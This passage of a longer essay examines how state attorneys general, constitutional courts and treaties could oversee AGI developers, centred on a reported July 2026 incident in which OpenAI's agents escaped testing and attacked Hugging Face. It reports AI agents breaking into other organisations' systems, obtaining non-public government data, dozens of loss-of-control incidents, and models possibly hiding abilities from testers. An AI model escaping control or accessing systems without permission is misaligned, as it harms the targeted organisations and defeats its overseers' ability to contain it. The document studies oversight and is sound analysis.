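The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, was the first serious test of these rights. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI had done it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

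| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents begin exchanging messages on an improvised board |
| June | Agents obtain non-public data from Australian government websites, according to California's complaint |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
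| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general write to Sam Altman |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports |
| September | Bonta opens a formal investigation and later serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The public therefore learned of the attack five days before it learned who was behind it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If staff ignored the signs, an official with the right to question engineers might have found out in June, but if everyone missed them, only someone examining the agents' activity could have raised the alarm.

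California's memorandum did not help with either problem. None of the four changes that require notice had taken place, so Bonta had no paid experts to call on. A quarterly meeting would have helped only if the executives who attended knew about the escapes and mentioned them. Bonta had to use powers he already had to find out what had happened.

### Subpoenas and thin answers

A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, can reach much further than a shareholder's request to see board papers. In June 2026, before the attack, 42 attorneys general had served one on OpenAI about its effect on users. The subpoena covered advertising, health data, deep learning models and company policies, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), which relied on the Wall Street Journal's account.

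Alabama's subpoena grew out of the letter that 15 states had sent Altman in early August. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had raised a safety concern. Those people would be valuable witnesses, but engineers who expect their names to go to a state prosecutor may be less willing to put their worries in writing.

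Bonta served his own subpoena at the end of September and extended his inquiry to other security incidents. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also invites anyone with information to contact the office, so OpenAI's staff can reach a guardian without going through management.

By mid-November he had received little that he considered useful. In the complaint, his office describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which took the passage from the trade publication CyberScoop. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a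 software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

OpenAI told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*, an Italian report on the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. If that figure is right, the office knew of more than 50 incidents that outsiders did not.

Bonta has described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar. In all 80, OpenAI reported losing control, but nobody has shown that all of them were cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell because, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions about them.

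He sued less than two months after serving the subpoena, rather than asking a judge to enforce it. A lawsuit allows discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that much may stay hidden if the parties settle before trial.

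### What California wants from OpenAI

California filed its suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one of them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

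The other claim is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Courts have extended this old doctrine well beyond smoke and blocked roads, but slowly. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for promoting lead paint, and the case settled in 2019 for $305 million.

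The state wants the court to order better safeguards and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. This would be more useful than a general instruction to be careful, because an inspector could check whether the monitoring exists and works.

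California is also asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents and two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A penalty that small would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the judge counted each misleading statement, or each person who saw one, as a violation. At up to $2,500 per violation, a million violations would cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under similar laws, based on hundreds of thousands of misleading communications about pelvic implants. How the judge counts violations may therefore matter more than the maximum penalty for each one.

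OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major laboratories have found. It told the Associated Press that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to recognise agents that depart from their instructions. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests.

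But that argument could hurt OpenAI in court. Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The more widely laboratories recognised the problem, the harder it is for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected it. The company would do better to show that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time. No court has ruled on any of this.

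### A consumer case against a charity

California's case, as reported, is about misleading and endangering the public, and a state could make similar accusations against a company with no charitable mission. Neither of California's claims is for breach of the memorandum or of a charitable trust. Charity law could still come in through the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

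Bonta had good reasons to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The memorandum contains no promise to keep agents inside a test environment, so he would have had to rely on its broad clauses about safety and the mission. Under charity law, he would probably have had to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, which is harder than showing that the company's public statements were false. The Unfair Competition Law also carries penalties, and a win could frighten OpenAI's competitors, which have signed no memorandum.

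The drawback is that the case may never address the charter. A court could order better monitoring without asking whether the safety committee knew about the escapes, whether it could have stopped the tests, or whether directors who sit on both boards had done their duty to the nonprofit. Those questions would be central to a charity case, where a judge could also remove directors.

The Foundation is also an odd defendant, because Bonta is responsible for protecting its assets and any penalty it pays will come out of money meant for charity. He may have included the Foundation because its committee oversees safety, or because an order against only the company would not bind the body that controls it. If he wins, a judge could spare the charity by imposing most of the penalties on the company.

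Bonta has not publicly tried to reopen the restructuring either. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 groups asked him to revisit his agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The remedies that International Business Times UK lists do not include undoing the deal. He reserved his rights, so he could still bring a charity case, but he would have to explain what had changed since he agreed not to object.

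### Florida asks a judge to stop new models

Florida has no special authority over OpenAI as a charity, yet it has asked for more than California has. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint relies on his office's power to enforce consumer law and bring other claims in the public interest.

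On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ended. The order would bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Most of his other requests concerned children, personal data and advertising.

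Anyone seeking an injunction usually has to prove that they will suffer harm that money cannot repair. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that Florida need only show it is substantially likely to win, because it is enforcing a statute that expressly provides for injunctions. If the judge agrees, a state could stop a dangerous project sooner than a private plaintiff could.

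Florida still faces objections. The models are built mainly in California, and a county judge in Florida may not want to govern research on the other side of the country. Somebody would also have to choose the third party and decide what it should test for. OpenAI could say that the emergency had passed, because three days earlier it had announced a pause in training its most capable models. Florida could answer that OpenAI would decide for itself when to end the pause.

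No ruling had been reported by 27 October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* recounted the request. Even four weeks is a long time to wait for an order meant to stop something dangerous, and OpenAI would have been free to resume training in the meantime.

### Elections, jobs and Washington

An attorney general has to think about voters. This can encourage action, since many people are worried about AI, but it also favours cases that are easy to explain. A case about harm to children is easier to campaign on than one about the voting rules of a safety committee. Priorities can also change after an election. Hindustan Times notes that Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida whom Trump endorsed, saw AI as a driver of the economy, though he also favoured protecting children from its harms. A new attorney general could settle or drop a case that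 a predecessor began.

The office also has many other duties. Bonta's announcement of the OpenAI subpoena mentions chatbots for children, toys that contain chatbots and sexual images made with Grok, and his department also handles criminal appeals and ordinary consumer fraud. He would need specialists to judge whether a test environment was secure. The state can hire them, but the memorandum lets it make OpenAI pay for them only when it reviews one of the four listed changes.

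California also has a lot to lose if AI companies leave. They attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August study that the Los Angeles Times cites. The newspaper adds that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in California, and its first commitment is to keep both headquarters there.

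This did not stop Bonta from suing, but it might influence what he would accept in a settlement, particularly if OpenAI threatened to move. Delaware has a similar interest, because it earns a large share of its revenue from companies that incorporate there.

The federal government is a bigger threat to the states' powers. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for one national standard in place of "50 discordant state ones". The Federal Communications Commission had asked whether it could override state AI laws, and Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to its inquiry (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can pass a law that overrides it.

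The effect would depend on what Congress wrote. A statute aimed at state AI rules might override California's reporting requirements but not its general fraud and nuisance laws. The power to supervise charities would probably be the safest, since it has little to do with technology. But a broad enough statute could forbid states to use their general laws against AI developers, and then Bonta's suit and Uthmeier's might both fail.

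### Companies with no charity behind them

An attorney general can enforce a charitable purpose only where a charity is involved. Google, Meta and Anthropic are not charities, and no charity controls them. If Anthropic's directors neglected its stated public benefit, Bonta could not sue them to enforce it. He could still act if the company deceived its customers or endangered the public, as he did when he opened an investigation of Grok in January 2026.

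Even OpenAI could move partly outside the attorneys general's oversight. If the Foundation gave up its Class N shares, as the memorandum allows, it would remain a charity supervised by the states but would no longer control the company. Bonta should get 21 days' notice if giving up the shares counts as a change of control, a term the memorandum does not define. He would then have to decide quickly whether to go to court, because afterwards he would supervise only a very rich grant-maker with little say over AI.

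While the charity keeps control, the attorneys general have advantages over other guardians. OpenAI's directors cannot dismiss them, and its investors cannot outvote them. A shareholder would need $17 billion of stock to sue over the balancing duty, but Bonta needed none, and he could demand documents before he had enough evidence for a lawsuit. If he and Jennings lost interest, officials in other states could still act under their own consumer laws, and some of those officials belong to the other party and are not beholden to California's technology industry.

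An attorney general's powers also pass to each successor. Under California's ten-year limit for suing, an attorney general elected in 2034 might still be able to sue over the 2025 restructuring. The best argument would probably be that OpenAI had given Bonta false information, and the evidence might come from the case Bonta has just begun.

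## Constitutional courts

A state attorney general can do very little about an AGI programme that the national government runs, but a judge can do more because the programme must obey the constitution and the statute that created it. Many countries leave constitutional questions to a special court, following a design that the legal scholar Hans Kelsen drafted for Austria in 1920. In the United States, any court can rule on them, subject to appeal.

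### When the constitution applies

The simplest case is a national programme whose statute limits what it may do. Suppose the statute forbids officials from deploying a system that outside testers have not approved. If they deployed one anyway, a court could declare the deployment unlawful. But a legislature can usually amend a statute by simple majority, and once it removes the limit, the court has nothing to enforce. A limit in the constitution would last longer, because most constitutions are much harder to amend.

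Constitutions mainly restrain governments, so they seldom apply to a private laboratory, but they can apply to a state-run company. In 1995 the US Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as part of the government for free speech purposes because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government appointed most of its board. An AGI company set up in the same way would have to respect the Constitution. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in 2011, holding that the company running Frankfurt airport had to respect protesters' basic rights because public bodies owned most of its shares. A German government that bought most of an AI laboratory would probably bring it under the constitution too.

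A constitution can also invalidate part of a charter. Congress used to let agencies make decisions that one of its houses could cancel, until the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A clause that let a congressional committee veto a training run would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason. The clause might still work in practice. Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005) cites a count of more than 200 new statutes with legislative vetoes in the ten years from 1983. An agency that wants money from a committee next year has good reason to respect its veto, but nobody could enforce the veto in court if the agency ignored it.

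### Who can start a case

Judges can hear a case only if someone brings it to them, and countries differ widely on who may do so.

| Route | Who can start it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| American lawsuit | A person or organisation that the government has harmed | The harm is concrete, and a ruling would probably remedy it |
| German abstract review | The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament | They doubt or dispute that a law is constitutional |
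| German constitutional complaint | Anyone | The state has violated the complainant's own basic rights, and other courts have usually given no relief |
| South Korean impeachment of a president | Two-thirds of the National Assembly | The president has seriously broken the law |

The American rule that plaintiffs must show a personal injury can exclude even legislators. In 1997 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by six members of Congress against a statute that let the president cancel individual items of spending, because they had suffered no such injury. A year later it struck down the statute in a case brought by New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers, who stood to lose money. An American AGI programme could therefore break its statute for years without causing anyone an injury that would let them sue.

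Abstract review avoids this problem, since a parliamentary minority can bring a case without having suffered any harm. In Germany, that minority must include a quarter of the Bundestag's 630 members, which is 158. In the 2025 election the far-right AfD won 152 seats, and the Greens and the Left won 149 between them. Neither side of the opposition could reach 158 without the other or some members of the governing parties. Abstract review also tests only laws, so it could miss misconduct by a secret project operating under a valid law.

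Anyone can file a constitutional complaint in Germany, but only one or two in a hundred succeed. Rogowski describes how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the US Supreme Court responded to growing caseloads by creating procedures to select which cases get a full hearing.

In 2010 Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that the particle collider at CERN would create black holes and destroy the Earth. She wanted Germany to use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments. The judges replied that even a danger this large did not excuse her from explaining coherently how it could come about. Someone who complained about AGI would have better evidence, because people who build the technology have published their own estimates of the risk. The court has also become more open to arguments about the future. In 2021 it partly upheld complaints from young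 people who argued that weak climate targets would force the state to restrict their freedom severely later on.

### Why governments obey

A court that rules against a government usually needs that government to carry out the ruling. Alexander Hamilton made this point in *Federalist 78* (1788), an essay urging Americans to adopt their Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Governments often obey anyway, and political scientists have tried to explain why.

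Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats enforcing limits on a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simple example, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, A and B, and wants to take away A's rights. With illustrative numbers, A would lose 3 if it lost its rights, and each group would lose 1 by resisting. If both groups resist, the ruler falls, but if only one does, the ruler wins. A would accept a loss of 1 to avoid losing 3, but it can't succeed without B. B has nothing at stake today, so it doesn't resist, and the ruler can go on mistreating A with B's support.

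Group B has a reason to help group A if it expects to be the next victim and expects A to help in return. The two groups must also agree on what counts as a violation, which is difficult because they may want different things from the state. A constitution with clear limits helps them agree. Officials then respect those limits because exceeding them would unite people who would otherwise stay divided. When the text is unclear, a court ruling can serve the same purpose, since everyone learns from it at the same moment that the government has exceeded its limits.

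Vanberg's model concerns a government that has already lost a case and is deciding whether to evade the ruling. Write *b* for what the government gains by evading, *c* for what it loses if voters notice and punish it, and *q* for the chance that they notice. In simplified form, the government complies when

*q* × *c* > *b*.

Suppose a government would gain four seats at the next election by evading a ruling, but would lose 20 in a backlash if voters noticed. It should comply if the chance that they notice is above 4/20, or 20%. It therefore obeys in a famous dispute, where a 90% chance of notice means an expected loss of 18 seats to backlash, and evades in an obscure one, where a 10% chance means an expected loss of only two. If the court becomes less popular and a backlash would take away only ten seats, the government should comply only if the chance of notice is above 40%.

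Vanberg's German cases illustrate both conditions. In 1992 the court struck down a fixed payment to political parties. Two years later parliament replaced it with a bonus on each party's first five million votes, which had much the same effect. Few voters follow the details of party finance. The court's August 1995 ruling against a Bavarian rule that put a crucifix in every public elementary classroom was widely followed, but many people sided with Bavaria. More than 700,000 people there signed a petition against the ruling, and the state's new law still required the crosses. Public attention gave the state government no reason to comply, because the voters who were following the issue wanted it to resist.

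Judges can anticipate resistance to their rulings. *Signalling non-compliance threats* examines the German court's review of federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015. The court was less likely to strike down a policy if lawmakers had adopted it despite advice that it had constitutional problems, perhaps because this suggested they would resist a ruling. A high rate of compliance with a court's rulings can therefore exaggerate its power, since the court may have avoided conflicts it expected to lose.

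Amanda Driscoll, Michael Nelson and Jay Krehbiel tested whether people disapprove of a government that defies a court. They told survey respondents about a pandemic measure that a court had either upheld or struck down, and said the executive had gone ahead with it. They told Grossmann (2025), in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, that a ruling against the measure reduced public acceptance of it in the United States and Germany, but not in Poland and Hungary, whose courts had lost their independence. Nelson added that the effect was not enormous. In a later American survey, Democrats did not punish Donald Trump any further for ignoring a court, because they already disliked what he was doing. Only his own supporters could add to the opposition he already faced. The surveys asked about hypothetical cases, and real voters also care about prices and jobs.

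Governments may also obey courts because they expect to lose power one day and will then want the courts to protect them. Vanberg mentions this theory, among other explanations, in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*. This motive would be weaker for leaders who expected AGI to keep them in office.

### South Korea, Poland and Hungary

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. He ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out of parliament and tried to track judges' whereabouts, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon for Abusing Emergency Power* (Won, 2025). Lawmakers still met that night and voted to end martial law. On 14 December they impeached him, which suspended him from office and sent the case to the Constitutional Court.

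South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon on 4 April 2025, 111 days after parliament impeached him. All eight judges agreed, including the conservatives (International IDEA, *Constitutional Court upholds President Yoon’s impeachment*, 2025). Yoon had vowed to fight to the end and never explicitly accepted the verdict, but his party said it would accept it, according to Newsday (2025). The country then had 60 days to elect a new president.

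This ruling did not require Yoon to do anything. He lost his power as soon as ministers, police and soldiers stopped treating him as president. The court was less effective that spring when it needed an official to act. On 27 February it held that the acting president had violated parliament's rights by refusing to appoint a judge whom parliament had chosen. The seat stayed empty until 8 April, which is why only eight judges ruled on Yoon.

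Poland's government defeated its constitutional court by refusing to publish a ruling. After winning the 2015 election, the Law and Justice party quickly passed a law that required at least 13 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal to hear its most important cases. On 9 March 2016, 12 judges struck the law down. The government called their ruling invalid because the law they had just rejected required 13. Under Poland's constitution, rulings take effect when the official gazette publishes them, and the prime minister controlled the gazette. The government did not publish this ruling until June 2018, and it added a note that the tribunal had issued it unlawfully. By then, the party's choice of judge had led the tribunal for more than a year.

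Hungary's government mostly changed the law instead of defying it. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution alone. That October the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. Within weeks, parliament passed the tax again and took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. It then increased the number of judges from 11 to 15 and filled the new seats itself. Until 2012 anyone in Hungary could ask the court to review a law without showing that it had harmed them, but the new constitution ended that right. Versteeg notes in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (2026) that these changes came after the court had repeatedly constrained the government.

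The main difference was whether another branch of government supported the court. In South Korea the opposition controlled parliament (Gong, 2025, *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*), and some of Yoon's own party voted to impeach him. In Poland and Hungary one party controlled both parliament and the government, so no other branch defended the court. Experience also helped the Polish and Hungarian leaders. Dodds and colleagues (2024) found that they were much more effective at undermining the courts when they returned to power than they had been the first time.

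Visibility mattered less than one might expect from Vanberg's model. Poland's refusal was public from the start and drew large protests, but most of the party's voters stayed loyal and it won another majority in the lower house in 2019. The government that replaced it in 2023 has also refused to publish the tribunal's rulings, arguing that some of the judges hold their seats unlawfully. Its legal argument is serious, but a party that captures a court gives its opponents a reason to ignore the court too.

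A national AGI programme would probably resemble the Polish and Hungarian cases more than the Korean one. A president and a legislature that had agreed to build AGI before a foreign rival would both dislike a ruling that slowed the programme. A court would be more likely to prevail if the programme divided them, for example because the president had hidden it from the legislature.

### A secret national project

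Suppose a government develops AGI in secret, under a statute that forbids it to use the system to monitor political opponents, and an opposition group suspects the government of doing so anyway. In the United States, the group might not get a hearing if the programme's secrecy kept it from proving that it was being monitored. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because they could not show that it was.

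If the group did have standing, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, killing nine people. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The government refused to show it even to the trial judge, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. It held that the privilege applies if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, no matter how badly the other side needs the evidence.

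The daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make a required modification, but not the secret equipment. The families accused the government of deceiving the court. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005, partly because even details of how a B-29 worked might have been useful to an enemy in the early 1950s. The government may have deceived the court or may have been protecting sensitive details, and this uncertainty is the problem with letting judges rule on a secret they have not seen.

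The state secrets privilege can end a whole case as well as keep a document out of it. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, said that the CIA had seized him by mistake and held him in Afghanistan. An American appeals court dismissed his suit in 2007 because a trial would have exposed state secrets. Almost everything about a secret AGI programme, including its existence, could count as a state secret.

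Judges also defer to officials on national security even when they have the evidence. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups had won an interim order that made the US Navy restrict its use of sonar near whales during training off California. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions, giving great weight to senior officers' opinion that realistic training was vital. German judges showed similar caution in 2016, when they let the government withhold from a parliamentary inquiry a list of search terms that the US National Security Agency had supplied to German intelligence. Any judge would find it hard to overrule a general who testified that a pause would let a foreign rival reach AGI first.

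Judges have good reasons for this deference. They have no intelligence service and do not face election, and a mistaken order could leave a country vulnerable. But they are deferring to the officials accused of breaking the law. In an AGI case, judges would also have trouble checking the technical evidence. Even specialists find it hard to tell whether a model can hide its abilities from its testers, and in a secret programme most of the specialists with access would work for the defendant.

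A court may also rule too late to undo the harm. Nelson told Grossmann that when the government abruptly stops funding an aid programme, nobody can later give patients the medicine they missed. A ruling in an AGI case would likewise come too late if the government had already deployed a system or lost control of one. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days and can be extended once. To get a longer interim order, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, which is hard when the government holds the evidence.

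### Closed hearings, court experts and fast rulings

A closed hearing lets judges see secret evidence without publishing it. Since 1978, the United States has had a secret court that rules on applications for intelligence surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. Its presiding judge said in 2013 that this figure was misleading, because the court had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications over a recent three-month period. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can challenge secret evidence on behalf of the people excluded from the hearing. But once the advocates have seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with the people they represent, who may be the only ones able to explain a misleading document.

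Closed hearings can give judges better evidence, but they also make it easier for the government to disobey the court. *The Politics of Judicial Procedures* (Krehbiel 2016) argues that public hearings strengthen constitutional courts by making people more likely to notice a breach. If closing the hearing cut the chance of notice to 5% in the example above, the government would expect to lose only one seat by evading a ruling worth four.

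The court could reduce this problem by publishing its order, and later whether the government had complied, while keeping the evidence secret. The public would have to trust judges whose reasons it could not read. In experiments in nine European countries, Engst and Gschwend found consistent support for an independent judiciary but warned that polarisation and declining trust in courts put it under strain. The court could also report disobedience to a legislative committee that has security clearance and could cut the programme's budget. This would work only if the committee was willing to confront the executive.

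Court-appointed experts would help most with the technical evidence. American federal judges can already appoint their own, and an expert with access to the model could run new tests instead of relying on the programme's reports. Few people would qualify, because an expert would need a security clearance and recent experience of the most advanced systems, and could have no stake in the programme or its competitors. The government decides who receives a clearance, so it could delay the case or exclude an expert it disliked.

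Fast-track review has worked before, even in wartime. President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, 55 days later, that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. In 1971 the Court ruled that newspapers could publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, just 15 days after the government first sued to stop them.

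In both cases the judges already had most of the facts. Truman had announced the seizure on national television, and the newspapers had copies of the documents. The steel case was also mainly about a legal question, whether the president had the power to take the mills. A court could rule about as quickly on an AGI programme if the question was whether outside testers had approved a system. If the question was whether the system was safe, a court-appointed expert might need months to test it, and the judges would have to decide whether to stop the programme in the meantime. The government would argue that waiting was too dangerous, and after *Winter* an American court might well accept that.

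## States that are parties to a treaty

A national court belongs to the same state as the programme it judges, and it depends on that state's officials and voters to get its rulings obeyed. A treaty can also give foreign governments a right to object. Several states could build AGI together, with the treaty as the project's charter. Or one state could host the project and promise the others to keep it within agreed limits, even if a private company runs it.

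In the second case, the treaty binds the host state, not the company. A foreign government would complain that the host had failed to control the project. The host could not defend itself by changing its law, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) forbids states to use domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Other governments could therefore still enforce limits that the host's legislature had repealed.

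### Which states may complain

A state injured by a breach of a treaty can always demand that the breach stop. For a long time it was unclear whether other parties to the treaty could do the same. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa in 1960 for imposing apartheid on South West Africa, now Namibia, which it governed under an international mandate. Six years later the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, dismissed the case because it found that neither country had a legal interest of its own in how South Africa treated the territory's people. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

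The court took a different view in *Belgium v. Senegal*. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of mass torture, had lived in Senegal since 1990, and Senegal had neither tried him nor sent him to Belgium for trial. Belgium sued under the Convention against Torture. The International Court of Justice (2012) held that every party to the convention owes its duties to all the others, so any party may ask the court to end a breach without having to show a special interest. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes partes*, meaning "towards all the parties".

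One judge, Serge Sur, denied in his *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur* that the convention contained any such duty on which Belgium could base its claim. The court has since gone further. The Gambia, in West Africa, sued Myanmar in 2019 under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue and that the victims were not Gambians. The judges dismissed this objection by 15 votes to one, according to the law firm Fietta.

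Bangladesh was more affected than The Gambia, because hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled there. The International Court of Justice (2022) held that this did not take away any other party's right to sue. Bangladesh itself might have had trouble suing, because it had joined the convention on condition that no dispute could go to the court without the consent of every state involved.

These cases matter for AGI because a breach may endanger everyone without injuring any particular state. If a host government released an untested system and nothing had yet gone wrong, no other state could point to a loss. A treaty could declare that each party owes its safety duties to all the others. A small state with no AI industry could then sue, though it would need evidence and money for lawyers.

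### The host must agree to a court

A state with standing still needs a court that has jurisdiction, and the ICJ can judge a state only if that state has consented. A state can accept the court's jurisdiction in general, or for disputes under a particular treaty. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain accepts it in general. The United States and China both joined the Genocide Convention but opted out of the clause that allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar.

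The court has refused to make exceptions for very serious accusations. In 2006 it dismissed a case accusing Rwanda of genocide in the Congo, because Rwanda had opted out of the same clause. Consent also limits which complaints a court can hear. *Questions relating to the obligation to prosecute or extradite*, a commentary on *Belgium v. Senegal*, explains that the judges had no jurisdiction over Belgium's claims under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. An AGI treaty would therefore need its own court clause and a ban on opting out. The two countries with the leading AI companies have often refused such terms.

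The ICJ is also slow. It took more than three years to decide Belgium's case and did not hear the main arguments about genocide in Myanmar until January 2026, over six years after The Gambia sued. But it can issue binding interim orders much sooner, and The Gambia got one after ten weeks.

Senegal obeyed the judgment against it by setting up a special court with the African Union, and that court sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016. But Senegal gave up little by trying a foreign former dictator. When the ICJ ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua, the United States rejected the ruling. Nicaragua turned to the Security Council, which can enforce ICJ judgments, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. The United States or China could do the same after losing a case about AGI.

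### What states can do without a court

States that cannot use a court can pressure the offender directly. Any government may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling aid or refusing to sell advanced equipment. An injured state may also take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, that would normally break its own obligations to the offender. It must first demand that the breach stop, and its response must be proportionate and must not involve force.

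The law is less clear on whether states may take countermeasures in response to a breach that did not injure them. The UN's International Law Commission deliberately left this question open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A treaty could answer it by specifying what each party may do after a breach and who decides whether one has occurred.

Withholding supplies hurts both sides. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China in November 2026, and China could resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America. China's suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither country was enforcing a treaty, but the dispute suggests that guardians would have to expect retaliation. A state might also hope that others would punish the offender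 and suffer the resulting harm.

If one party's serious breach of a treaty radically changes the position of all the parties, the Vienna Convention lets any other party suspend its own obligations, a rule that suits arms control. In an AGI treaty, the rule would be fair to states that had held back while a rival raced ahead, but it would also allow all the other parties to race.

The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them. It did so against Iraq in 1990, but the leading AI projects are in America and China, which both have a veto.

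### How nuclear inspectors find a breach

Foreign governments cannot act on a breach they don't know about, so arms treaties usually provide for inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, attach seals and install cameras to check that nothing has gone missing. For highly enriched uranium, the agency tries to detect within a month the loss of 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope, roughly enough for one bomb.

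This system can miss a plant that a state never declared, as it did in Iraq before 1991. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and lets inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. The agency can also ask for a special inspection elsewhere. It carried one out in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request, but North Korea refused another the next year.

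If inspectors find a breach or cannot do their work, the agency's director general tells its Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The board can declare that the state has not complied and report it to the Security Council. The inspectors cannot impose sanctions themselves, and the council does not have to act on the report.

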